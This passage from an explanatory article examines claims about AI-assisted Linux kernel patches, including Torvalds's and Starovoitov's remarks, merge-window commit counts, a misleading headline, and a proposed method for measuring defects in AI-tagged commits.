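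Torvalds also passed on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, the BPF maintainer, that BPF fixes were now coming in faster than new bug reports. Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve.

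The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported this as BPF having "more AI-written fixes than bug reports". Torvalds hadn't said that AI wrote the BPF fixes, and neither he nor Starovoitov gave a number. The headline also changed his "much of this" to "most".

If Starovoitov is right, the backlog of BPF bugs is shrinking, but clearing it could still take a long time. With 50 new reports and 55 fixes a week, a backlog of 400 would take 80 weeks to clear. A shrinking backlog also doesn't contradict Stoakes's experience. Somebody has to review each fix, so developers can reduce the backlog of bugs in a part of the kernel while its reviewers fall further behind.

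### What the autumn figures measure

The 7.4 merge window was the largest on record, with 19,671 commits, 21 per cent more than the 16,267 for 7.3, according to a Phoronix count that Rudra reported. Every window since 7.0 had been larger than the one before. Torvalds attributed the size of the 7.4 window mainly to AI-driven work, which included bug fixes and patches that AI tools had suggested and developers had often rewritten. He preferred to get this work during the merge window because it would otherwise arrive as late fixes. He also thought that developers might be hurrying to get their work into 7.4 because they expected it to receive long-term support.

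| Figure or claim | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 19,671 commits in the 7.4 merge window | Everything Torvalds merged in about two weeks | How many of the commits involved AI |
| "Much of" the second 7.4 test version | Torvalds's impression of about a week's changes | Whether AI found the bugs, wrote the fixes or both |
| BPF fixes arriving faster than reports | Starovoitov's comparison of two rates in one part of the kernel | The size of the backlog and AI's share of the fixes |
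| "Half of what I see in review" | Stoakes's impression of his own review work | How much of it was slop, and what other reviewers see |
| 53.6 per cent of bugs found | Sashiko's performance on patches that people had reviewed | How many bugs AI-written patches introduce |

Lines of code are an even worse guide than commits. AMD graphics headers made up about a third of the 7.4 patch. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) attributed much of the first test version's size to automated updates with Coccinelle, which doesn't use AI.

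None of these figures shows whether AI-assisted patches contain more bugs than others. There appears to be no published count of defects or reverts in AI-assisted kernel patches, although people have argued about their quality since 2025. The number of fixes can't replace such a count, because some of the bugs fixed are much older than any kernel code written with LLMs. One, fixed in the seventh test version of 7.2, had been in the memory management code for eight years.

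A researcher could attempt such a count with the 1,884 commits tagged as AI-assisted that LWN found in 7.3. After a year or two, the researcher could check how often the "Fixes:" tags on later patches pointed to those commits, and compare that rate with the rate for untagged commits of similar size from the same parts of the kernel.

The comparison would have two serious faults. Contributors who followed the disclosure rule may be more careful than average, which would make AI look better than it is. Many of the untagged commits also involved AI, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller than it was. If LLMs helped with half of all the patches in 7.3, more than four in ten of the untagged ones were AI-assisted. Later releases won't provide a better sample, because contributors no longer have to add the tag.
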